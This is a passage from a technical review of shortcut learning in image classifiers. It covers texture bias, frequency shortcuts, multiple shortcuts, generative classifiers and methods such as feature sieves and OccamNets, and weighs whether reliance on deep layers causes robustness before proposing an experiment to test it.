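Another possibility is that robust networks use different features, whichever layers compute them. According to Hesse and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape. They used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network that classifies this image as an elephant is relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues also linked a stronger preference for shape to better accuracy and robustness.

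Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network gives 200 shape answers and 300 texture answers for 1,000 images, while another gives 20 and 30. Both have a shape bias of 0.40, although the second network's answers match the shape or texture in only 50 images. The measure compares how often a network uses each kind of feature, but not how well it uses either.

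The matched comparisons also show that increasing shape bias is neither sufficient nor necessary for a large gain in OOD robustness. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72, but OOD robustness only from 0.60 to 0.63. Self-supervised training followed by finetuning raised OOD robustness from 0.58 to 0.73, while shape bias stayed almost the same.

Texture bias could be part of the depth explanation, since a small patch of the image is often enough to identify a texture. If networks that relied more on deep layers also had a stronger shape bias, the two accounts would describe the same networks in different terms. But a network can detect shape in one layer and texture in another without relying on the deeper layer.

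### Frequency shortcuts

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns represent gradual changes, such as shading, and high-frequency patterns represent fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a network to recognise a class. People cannot easily spot such a shortcut by looking at the images.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a faster way to search for frequency shortcuts. The method divides the frequencies into large blocks, keeps a random 60% of them and measures how well the network classifies training images that contain only those frequencies. After many random draws, it keeps the best selections for each class and repeats the process within them, using smaller blocks. Six rounds leave about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶ is 4.7%).

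The researchers then filtered the test images in the same way. They counted a class as subject to a shortcut if the network still recognised more than a chosen share of its images. The most extreme case was "window screen", a fine mesh. A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the original images and 94% of the filtered ones. However, this score does not count false alarms, so a network that answered "window screen" for every filtered image would score 100%.

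Wang and colleagues tested two ResNets and two transformers on several kinds of shift:

| Test images | Accuracy on shortcut classes compared with other classes |
|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, a newer set of similar photographs | higher |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | higher |
| Adversarial changes | higher |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about the same |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | lower |

Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures. They helped when the test images preserved the object's texture and hurt when the object was shown as a painting or toy with a different texture. In this report's terms, the same texture is a core feature under the first shift and a shortcut feature under the second.

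This comparison is between classes, and some classes with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise. But a comparison between networks gave a similar result. A compact transformer called CCT and a ResNet-50 both scored about 80% on ImageNet. CCT had more classes with frequency shortcuts, but it scored higher on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). The researchers suggest that CCT could use these shortcuts without losing the ability to use other features.

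### When low frequencies are the shortcut

In some tasks, texture defines the class, so it is not always the less reliable feature. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tissue samples, textiles, types of ground and AI-generated images. They found that networks trained on these images relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which represent background properties such as shading and camera effects.

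To test whether this did harm, they removed more and more low frequencies from the training and test images, training a new network each time. ID accuracy improved by up to 10%. On tissue samples, for example, a ResNet-50 went from 84% to 88%. The higher frequencies must therefore have contained useful information that the original networks had neglected. The gain on the everyday objects in CIFAR-10 was only 0.6%, though.

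The effect on OOD accuracy depended on which frequencies the shift changed:

- Fog mainly alters low frequencies. It reduced the accuracy of the original networks by up to 70%, and pruning improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.
- Gaussian blur mainly removes high frequencies. The original networks hardly suffered from it, because they made little use of those frequencies. After pruning, accuracy on blurred images rose in some cases and fell in others. The networks had learned better features, but the blur damaged exactly those features.
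- New backgrounds in NICO++, a set of photographs of everyday objects in different surroundings, gave a gain of up to 8%.

A network that avoids one shortcut can become more vulnerable to a different shift. The researchers note that pruning made fog's effect on high frequencies matter more, so accuracy in fog stayed well below in-distribution accuracy.

They ran similar tests on large pretrained models, training only a linear layer on top. Removing low frequencies improved the ID accuracy of DINOv2 by up to 1.5% but sharply reduced that of CLIP, which relied more heavily on them. Yet vision-language models like CLIP were by far the most robust to renditions in Hesse and colleagues' comparison, so heavy use of low frequencies does not by itself make a network fragile. The ResNets had trained on filtered images, but CLIP's frozen layers had not adapted to them, so part of CLIP's drop in accuracy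 may come from the unfamiliar input.

The features a network uses could affect robustness independently of depth, because filtering the images improved robustness without any change to the architecture. Filtering could also make a network rely more on its deep layers, if the fine patterns that remain need more layers than overall shading does. A convolutional network may need few layers to use shading, since it can average early activations over the whole picture. Şirin and colleagues measured frequencies but not layers, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

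Their distinction between shape and texture tasks also helps to interpret Dependency Depth Bias. The score correlated with OOD accuracy both on PACS, where sketches lose most of their texture, and on Camelyon17, where texture is essential for recognising diseased tissue. If deep-layer reliance meant only that a network ignores texture, we would have little reason to expect a positive correlation on Camelyon17. Either deep-layer reliance reflects something more general than a preference for shape, or a shared cause such as pretraining produces both correlations.

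### Several shortcuts in one network

Most benchmarks test one shortcut at a time, but a network can learn several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues discovered a shortcut in ImageNet that affects the class "carton". Many of the carton images in the training set have a Chinese watermark, often with the name of a carton factory, but none in the validation set do. The researchers built ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation image.

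The watermark reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across all the models tested was 10.7 points. Larger models and models with more pretraining data usually lost less accuracy, but every model lost some. Even CLIP lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points, perhaps because its pretraining data also include cartons with watermarks.

Some of this drop may come from the watermark covering part of the picture rather than from the shortcut. The clearest evidence for the shortcut is that the ResNet-50 recognised 40 percentage points more actual cartons with the watermark than without it, even though the watermark made the cartons harder to see.

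The researchers then tried to remove individual shortcuts by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on altered images. Each column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the relevant cue changes, so values closer to zero are better:

| Images used for retraining | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons only | Altered texture | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
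| Altered textures | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Altered backgrounds | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Added watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |

Altering textures reduced reliance on texture but slightly increased reliance on watermarks and backgrounds. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the change from +30 to +36 for cartons amounts to three images.

The side effects are much larger in UrbanCars, a dataset that the researchers built with two shortcuts. The task is to distinguish city cars from country cars. In the training set, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. The researchers compared ordinary training with the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which uses labels for the shortcut to give more weight to groups the network handles badly:

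| Shortcut labels used in training | ID accuracy | Drop when background is uncommon | Drop when object is uncommon | Drop when both are uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When trained with labels for only one shortcut, the network relied less on that shortcut and more than twice as much on the other. In ordinary training, the network also learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of test cases and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

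Multiple shortcuts complicate the depth explanation but are not an alternative to it. If a network computes one shortcut in its early layers and another in its late layers, relying more on deep layers could reduce its use of the first and increase its use of the second. A single score such as Dependency Depth Bias would not show these opposite changes.

### The training objective

An ordinary classifier is discriminative, which means it learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability of an image given its label. To classify an image, it chooses the label with the largest value of p(x | y)p(y), where p(y) is how common the label is. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) proposed that learning p(x | y) makes a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts, because it has to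 model the whole image, including the bird as well as the background.

The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a picture. It adds noise to the test image, predicts that noise once for each possible label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. The text classifier uses a language model that starts from a label and predicts the words that follow. Every model was trained from scratch, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the results, and no out-of-distribution data was used to choose settings.

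The table compares ordinary classifiers with generative ones. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it is accuracy on images from a new hospital:

| Dataset | Ordinary: ID / shifted | Generative: ID / shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
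| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under all five shifts, although an ordinary classifier with rebalanced classes came close on CelebA, at 68.9%. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative and ordinary classifiers lay on the same line when out-of-distribution accuracy was plotted against in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so the generative classifiers' higher ID accuracy explains their improvement. On CelebA and CivilComments, they lay above the line and therefore had effective robustness. The Camelyon17 results were too noisy to tell which was the case.

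Model size or architecture might explain some of the difference on images, since the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 had 26 million. Larger ResNets, with up to 152 layers, did no better on Waterbirds, but their architecture still differs from a diffusion model's. On CivilComments, where the architecture and number of parameters were the same, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with the discriminative objective and 61.4% with the generative one. Training the discriminative model to predict the text as well, without conditioning on the label, did not help (35.4%). The benefit therefore seems to depend on modelling the input for each label separately.

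### Why the generative objective might help

The researchers illustrate the effect with a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve around y with standard deviation σ. The shortcut feature has size B and the same sign as y in 90% of cases. Other features are noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud. With plenty of data, it gives an independent feature a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class:

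core weight = 2/σ²

shortcut weight = 1.6B / 0.36B² = 4.4/B

The shortcut feature has a value of B or −B, and it raises or lowers the score by 4.4 points, whatever B is. Amplifying the shortcut therefore doesn't increase its effect on the score, unlike in the networks of Hermann and colleagues. With σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes about 89 points on average, and the shortcut hardly matters. With σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes only 5.6 points on average. If the shortcut then points to the wrong class, the classifier is right only about 63% of the time.

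This agrees with the experiments of Li, Kumar and Pathak. At the lower value of σ, the generative method was much better than logistic regression, a discriminative method, when the shortcut indicated the wrong class. At the higher value, it was worse both in and out of distribution. Generative classifiers favour features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them. They are also slow, because a diffusion classifier has to process several noisy copies of an image for every possible label.

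In larger models, the researchers looked at how much each training example still contributed to learning. For the discriminative model on CivilComments, the gradient from examples that fit the shortcut quickly fell towards zero. The generative model's gradient did not shrink, because the model could always improve its prediction of the text.

This mechanism could work by making the network rely more on deep layers. When a short path and a long path learn at the same time, the short path removes the error before the long path has learned much. A generative objective leaves more error to learn from, so long paths could continue to develop after short ones have learned the background. But the mechanism would also favour core features computed in the same layers as the shortcut, in which case the objective would improve robustness without any shift towards deeper layers.

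## Is reliance on deep layers a cause of robustness or a symptom?

Whether deep-layer reliance makes a network more robust depends on what would happen to its OOD accuracy if the reliance changed while the data and the pretraining stayed the same. Three hypotheses give different answers:

- The reliance hypothesis: if training pushes a network to depend more on its later layers, it becomes more accurate OOD, wherever the core feature is computed.
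- The common-source hypothesis: something else, such as pretraining, raises both deep-layer reliance and OOD accuracy by separate routes. Raising reliance alone does nothing for OOD accuracy.
- The core-feature hypothesis: networks that use core features are robust, and they rely on deep layers only because core features usually take more layers to compute.

Reliance on deep layers cannot make a network robust by itself, so the reliance hypothesis has to be about training. In the ten-block example, the version that computes 3b + s misclassifies every waterbird on land. Suppose block 9 copies the background b, and the last layer uses the copy instead of the original. Switching off block 9 now changes the score by 3, so the network relies heavily on a late block, but it still classifies every image as before. More reliance can only help if it comes with a change in what the network computes.

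The table shows what should happen to OOD accuracy if training raises reliance while data and pretraining stay fixed:

| Where the features are computed | Reliance hypothesis | Common-source hypothesis | Core-feature hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut early, core feature late | rises | no change | rises |
| Both at the same depth | rises | no change | little change |
| Core feature early, shortcut late | rises | no change | falls |

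The core-feature hypothesis predicts a gain in the top row because the pressure makes the shortcut harder to use. So even if reliance is only a symptom in ordinary networks, raising it could help on some tasks. An experiment limited to early shortcuts cannot distinguish the reliance hypothesis from the core-feature hypothesis.

Peng and colleagues' networks differed in pretraining, so the correlation they found between Dependency Depth Bias and OOD accuracy is compatible with all three hypotheses. Hesse and colleagues found large differences in robustness between training methods but did not measure depth, so the common-source hypothesis is an inference from the two studies together. Other papers do make causal claims. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) argue in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* that simple features in the early layers spread through the rest of the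 network and prevent the later layers from learning complex ones, which is close to the core-feature hypothesis. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) recommend in *OccamNets* that a network use only as much depth as each image needs, which is almost the opposite of what the reliance hypothesis would suggest.

### Using a shallow network to find shortcuts

An early method used network depth only to find images that might contain a shortcut. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a hard recognition problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a very shallow network that classifies an image confidently has probably found a shortcut.

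Their method first trains a network with a single convolutional layer, followed by a linear classifier. A much larger network, ResNet-56 or VGG-11, then trains on the same images, but the loss for each image is multiplied by a weight:

w = 1 − p

where p is the probability that the shallow network gives to the correct label. Suppose that 30% of the images contain a shortcut, and that the shallow network gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 for these images and 0.6 for the rest. The weights are then 0.02 and 0.4, and the shortcut images' share of the total weight drops from 30% to about 2%.

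Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added a shortcut to 30% of the training images. The shortcut was either a three-pixel line in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint noise pattern for each class. After ordinary training, accuracy was low on test images that carried the wrong class's shortcut. After the two-stage method, accuracy on these images was almost as high as on images with a helpful shortcut or no shortcut.

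The first network had to be shallow for this to work. A simple classifier using weights from the shallow network could tell with 91.5% accuracy which training images contained the coloured line. When the weights came from another network as large as the main one, accuracy was 70.0%, the same as labelling every image ordinary. The method also helped less on easy pairs of classes, such as frogs and ships, possibly because one layer was enough to learn something about the objects themselves.

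These results show that some shortcuts need very few layers, but the method does not isolate the effect of using deep layers. It changes how much each training image counts, which is similar to training on a dataset with fewer shortcuts. The larger network can still use any of its layers. Dagaev and colleagues measured that network's accuracy but not its reliance on particular layers, so all three hypotheses remain possible.

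Another experiment by Dagaev and colleagues also shows that nominal depth doesn't protect against shortcuts. They trained a one-layer classifier and a ResNet-56 on digits whose colour indicated the class. The one-layer classifier scored 97.0% on new coloured digits and 61.7% on ordinary ones, while ResNet-56 fell from 99.9% to 38.4%. ResNet-56 also seemed more prone to shortcuts than VGG-11. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that skip connections could be the reason, since they carry low-level information past the later layers, but the two networks differ in other ways too.

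### Suppressing what the early layers contain

The feature sieve acts on the layers themselves and gives every image the same weight. Tiwari and Shenoy attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps:

1. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer's activations. The main network does not change to help it, so the auxiliary network can only use features that are already there.
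2. At regular intervals, the auxiliary network stays fixed while the layers below it change to make its predictions uninformative.

The second step minimises a forgetting loss:

forgetting loss = −(1/n) Σ log q_k

where n is the number of classes and q_k is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to class k. With two classes, probabilities of 95% and 5% give a loss of 1.52, and equal probabilities give the minimum, 0.69. Meanwhile, the main network continues to learn the label from whatever information survives.

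Tiwari and Shenoy report these accuracies for a ResNet-18. BAR contains photographs of activities, such as climbing, on backgrounds that always match the activity in training and differ in the test. NICO shows animals, some of them in surroundings that were absent from training, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ImageNet classifiers got wrong:

| Test | Ordinary training | Feature sieve |
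|---|---|---|
| BAR, settings chosen on ID images | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| BAR, settings chosen on OOD images | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| CelebA, images that contradict the shortcut | 52.5% | 88.0% |
| NICO | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 40.0% |

The 30-point gain in the first row may partly reflect a weak baseline, because Shrestha and colleagues report 51.3% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same dataset. The other gains are still large.

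In tests on images that joined a digit and a photograph, a linear probe could partly read the photograph's class from the early layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but less well from the later layers, where the digit dominated. With the sieve, the probe read the digit less well and the photograph better from the later layers.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. When the digit no longer predicted the label, the sieve reached 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. On the easier task of coloured digits, the sieve reached 99.5% when the colour no longer predicted the label, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training. Removing the simple feature evidently let the network learn the digit's shape, but was not enough for it to learn the photographs well.

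For both tests, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the sieve's settings using validation images in which only the desired feature predicted the label. When they made colour the desired feature, the same procedure produced networks that were 99.6% accurate on images where only colour was informative and close to chance where only shape was. The method therefore has no built-in preference for features that take many layers, and keeps whichever feature predicts the label in the validation images. Tiwari and Shenoy also caution that simple, spurious and early-layer features are not exactly the same, and that a simple feature can be the best one for some datasets.

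The sieve also changes more than depth use, since it removes information from the early layers and so changes what the later layers receive. Tiwari and Shenoy measured what probes could read from each layer, but not which layers the predictions depended on. On CelebA, the sieve made gender harder for probes to read, particularly in the upper layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that networks encode gender late, so the sieve may also work against shortcuts that are not especially shallow.

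### Guiding every layer

A method aimed only at early layers could miss some shortcuts. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added small squares or noise spread over the whole image to chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, so that these shortcuts always matched the diagnosis of collapsed lung. Their probes detected the squares in later layers than the noise, so their method guided layers throughout the network.

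Their remedy is distillation, in which one network (the student, here a ResNet-18) learns to match the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher trains on a clean 20% of the data, and the student trains on the rest, which contains the shortcut. Besides the usual cross-entropy loss, the student has a second loss that compares the predictions of probes on its intermediate layers with those of probes on the teacher's:

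distillation loss = Σ KL(student's probe at layer i, teacher's probe at layer i)

The comparison also includes the two networks' final outputs. Another version has no teacher, and the second loss pushes the student's intermediate predictions towards equal probabilities for both classes. This is almost the same target as in the feature sieve.

The table gives results on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the disease. Each cell lists noise, a square in a fixed place and a square in a random place. The detection gap is the difference in the share of diseased patients detected between images that fit the training pattern and images that contradict it:

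| Training | AUC | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49 / 0.53 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Teacher guides final output only | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.66 / 0.42 |
| Teacher also guides 5 intermediate layers | 0.69 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.08 / 0.03 |
| Teacher also guides all 17 intermediate layers | 0.69 / 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.27 / 0.08 / 0.03 |
| No teacher, intermediate predictions pushed towards equal | 0.64 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.11 / 0.14 |

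A gap of 1.00 means the ordinary network detected the disease in every patient whose image fitted the pattern and in none of the others. On X-rays from a different institution, the student with five guided layers had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, about the same as a network trained on clean data (0.74). Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46 to 0.69.

The teacher is a serious confound because it passes on what it learned from clean images. It cannot account for the whole effect, since the same teacher helped much less when it guided only the final output. But this does not show that the student benefited from relying on later layers. When Boland and colleagues used five layers, they chose five new ones at random every epoch, so during training the guidance reached layers throughout the network.

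The version without a teacher comes closest to an intervention on depth use, since it needs no clean training images and weights every example equally. It reduced the detection gap from about 1.00 to between 0.11 and 0.35. But it penalises confident predictions at every intermediate layer, including late ones, and a network can reduce this penalty without changing how much its output depends on early connections. It also worked on the squares, which mostly affected later layers.

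The validation images could also have contributed to the improvement. Boland and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training, and the shortcut was balanced between the classes in these images. But ordinary training had the same advantage, so this cannot explain the difference on its own.

One of their measurements counts against a simple form of the reliance hypothesis. Probes could detect the disease at earlier layers in the students guided by the clean-data teacher than in those trained without a teacher or with one trained only on ImageNet. If robustness came from relying on later layers, the disease should have become detectable later in the most robust students. Probes don't measure which layers the output depends on, though, so the students' outputs might still have depended mostly on late layers.

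### Networks that stop early

An OccamNet can classify an image without running all its layers. Shrestha and colleagues added a classifier, called an exit, after each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-18. They used the first exit only during training. At each of the other three, a gate estimates the probability that the classifier is right, and the network stops there if the estimate is at least 50%.

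They tested the design on three biased datasets. In Biased MNIST, the digit occupies part of a larger picture, and six other properties, including its colour, its size and the letters around it, each match the digit in 95% of the training images. COCO-on-Places shows objects pasted onto backgrounds, and the test pairs them with familiar backgrounds that were not linked to any of the classes in training. The last dataset is BAR:

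| Dataset | ResNet-18 | OccamNet | Images leaving at the three exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 36.8% | 65.0% | 59.8% / 26.9% / 13.3% |
| COCO-on-Places | 35.6% | 43.4% | 36.5% / 13.9% / 49.6% |
| BAR | 51.3% | 52.6% | 23.7% / 20.3% / 55.9% |

The gain was largest on the dataset where most images exited early and smallest where most went through the whole network. This is the reverse of what the reliance hypothesis predicts, although three datasets are too few to establish a trend and the difference on BAR is within the variation between runs.

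The OccamNet differs from an ordinary ResNet in two other ways. First, its training loss gives less weight at later exits to images that earlier exits can handle. The weight is 1.1 − g, where g is the previous gate's score, so an image with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.2. This is close to the weighting of Dagaev and colleagues, except that the shallow classifier is part of the network. Second, another loss discourages the use of image regions that provide little evidence for the correct class.

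Shrestha and colleagues removed these components one at a time:

| Version | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| Full OccamNet | 65.0% | 43.4% |
| Equal weights for all images | 66.3% | 40.8% |
| No suppression of image regions | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| One exit at the end | 35.9% | 35.0% |

Reweighting therefore contributed little, and on Biased MNIST it did slight harm. The extra exits and the suppression of image regions were both important. The extra exits allow images to leave early, but they also train the middle layers to classify images directly, which could improve the network even for images that go all the way through. To separate these effects, researchers could send every test image to the last exit of a trained OccamNet and see whether accuracy falls.

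Results for individual shortcuts suggest why early exits might help on Biased MNIST. The ordinary network was 11 percentage points more accurate when the surrounding letters matched the training pattern than when they did not. In the OccamNet, this difference disappeared. For the digit's own colour, the difference shrank only from 46 points to 35. A classifier that stops early may be less able to use cues from elsewhere in the picture, but it can still use colour, which is available from the first layers. The OccamNet also suppresses image regions, which could have produced the same pattern by reducing the influence of the surroundings.

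On that reading, the result fits the core-feature hypothesis. If the middle layers can already recognise a digit's shape, later layers may mainly let the network make more use of the digit's context. The results make it doubtful that using more depth improves robustness on every task, though they do not contradict the correlation that Peng and colleagues found in vision transformers.

### A parity task outside vision

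Some evidence on depth comes from small transformers. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained them to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. As a shortcut, the networks could check whether the largest integer was odd or even, which gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples in one condition.

Chou and Hoang trained 30 networks of each design and counted how many, at some point, correctly classified all 2,048 examples in a test where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. Among one-layer networks, none of the 30 with one attention head succeeded, and one of the 30 with two heads did. Among two-layer networks, 16 with one head and 23 with two heads succeeded. The two-layer networks also learned the shortcut first, but many later replaced it with the true rule. The results were similar when the shortcut was the first number in the list instead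 of the largest.

Chou and Hoang varied the number of layers, not how much the networks relied on the second layer, and adding that layer also added parameters. They describe their analysis of the networks' internal changes as correlational. The advantage of depth also reversed in a task based on remainders after division by 3, where 15 of 30 one-layer networks succeeded under the most favourable condition, while no two-layer design had more than 8 successes. A second layer can therefore make it possible to abandon a shortcut, but it does not always make this more likely.

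### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

The methods above all change something besides depth use, and none of them trains on a measure of deep-layer reliance. A more direct test would start several copies of one pretrained vision transformer from the same weights and finetune them on the same images, with an additional penalty:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL(M without shallow connections, M)

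M is the network's probabilities for an image. "Without shallow connections" means that the signals running directly from the first six layers to the output are held at their averages, as in Peng and colleagues' circuits. A larger λ puts more pressure on the network to give the same answers without these signals. The early layers could still contribute through the later ones.

The experiment would need four groups of networks:

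1. no penalty
2. a penalty on direct connections from shallow layers, which should raise deep-layer reliance
3. a penalty on direct connections from deep layers, which should lower it
4. a penalty on a random selection of connections, to check whether any penalty of this kind improves robustness

Images that each join a digit to a photograph would make a good first dataset, because the same trained networks can be tested with either feature as the core. During training, both features always match the label. One test scrambles the digits, which makes the photograph the core feature, and the other scrambles the photographs, which makes the digit the core feature. The ordinary networks of Shah and colleagues relied on the digits alone, so the penalty should have plenty of room to make a difference.

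Relative to the group with no penalty, raising reliance should have these effects:

| Hypothesis | Accuracy with digits scrambled | Accuracy with photographs scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | rises | rises, or stays near 100% |
| Common source | no change | no change |
| Core feature | rises | falls |

Before training, probes would have to confirm that this transformer identifies the digits in earlier layers than it identifies the photographs. Blurring the digits slightly would also help, so that the unpenalised networks score below 100% and have room to improve in the second test.

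The next experiments should use natural images with several kinds of shift. Waterbirds tests reliance on the background, and PACS and Camelyon17 would allow comparison with the results of Peng and colleagues. CelebA is especially useful because networks encode gender in late layers, whereas hair colour may need fewer layers. If probes confirm this, the reliance hypothesis predicts that the shallow-connection penalty will improve accuracy on blond men, while the core-feature hypothesis predicts that the penalty will reduce it.

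ID accuracy has to match between the groups, or a better classifier could look like a more robust one. The researchers could use pilot runs to find penalty strengths that keep average ID accuracy within half a percentage point of the unpenalised group's. Discarding individual networks afterwards to make the averages match would be riskier, because the remaining networks might differ in other ways. The researchers should choose all settings without using OOD images. Otherwise, they could pick settings that steer the network towards the feature that works on those images, as happened with the feature sieve.

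The number of runs determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. If OOD accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, ten runs per group give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.9 points for the difference between two groups. Ten runs would then be enough to detect gains like those on COCO-on-Places, but not a gain like the 1.3 points on BAR. Repeating the experiment with other pretrained weights, such as CLIP's, would show whether the effect depends on pretraining.

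A network could also satisfy the penalty by copying the shortcut through a late layer, as in the example with block 9. This would raise its Dependency Depth Bias without changing the features it uses. The researchers would therefore need to test separately how strongly the predictions depend on each feature. If most networks did this, the experiment would provide little evidence for or against the reliance hypothesis, but it would show that Dependency Depth Bias is a poor training target.

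An easier test would change the features and measure reliance on deep layers instead. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained networks from the same pretrained weights on clean and skewed versions of the same images, so Dependency Depth Bias could be computed for both versions of their small vision transformer, DeiT-Ti. The core-feature hypothesis predicts a higher score after clean training on CIFAR-10, where this network encoded the watermark mostly in its early blocks. On CelebA, the difference should be smaller or reversed. If clean and skewed training gave similar scores on every dataset despite the large differences in accuracy, using core features would not explain why robust networks tend to rely on their deep layers.
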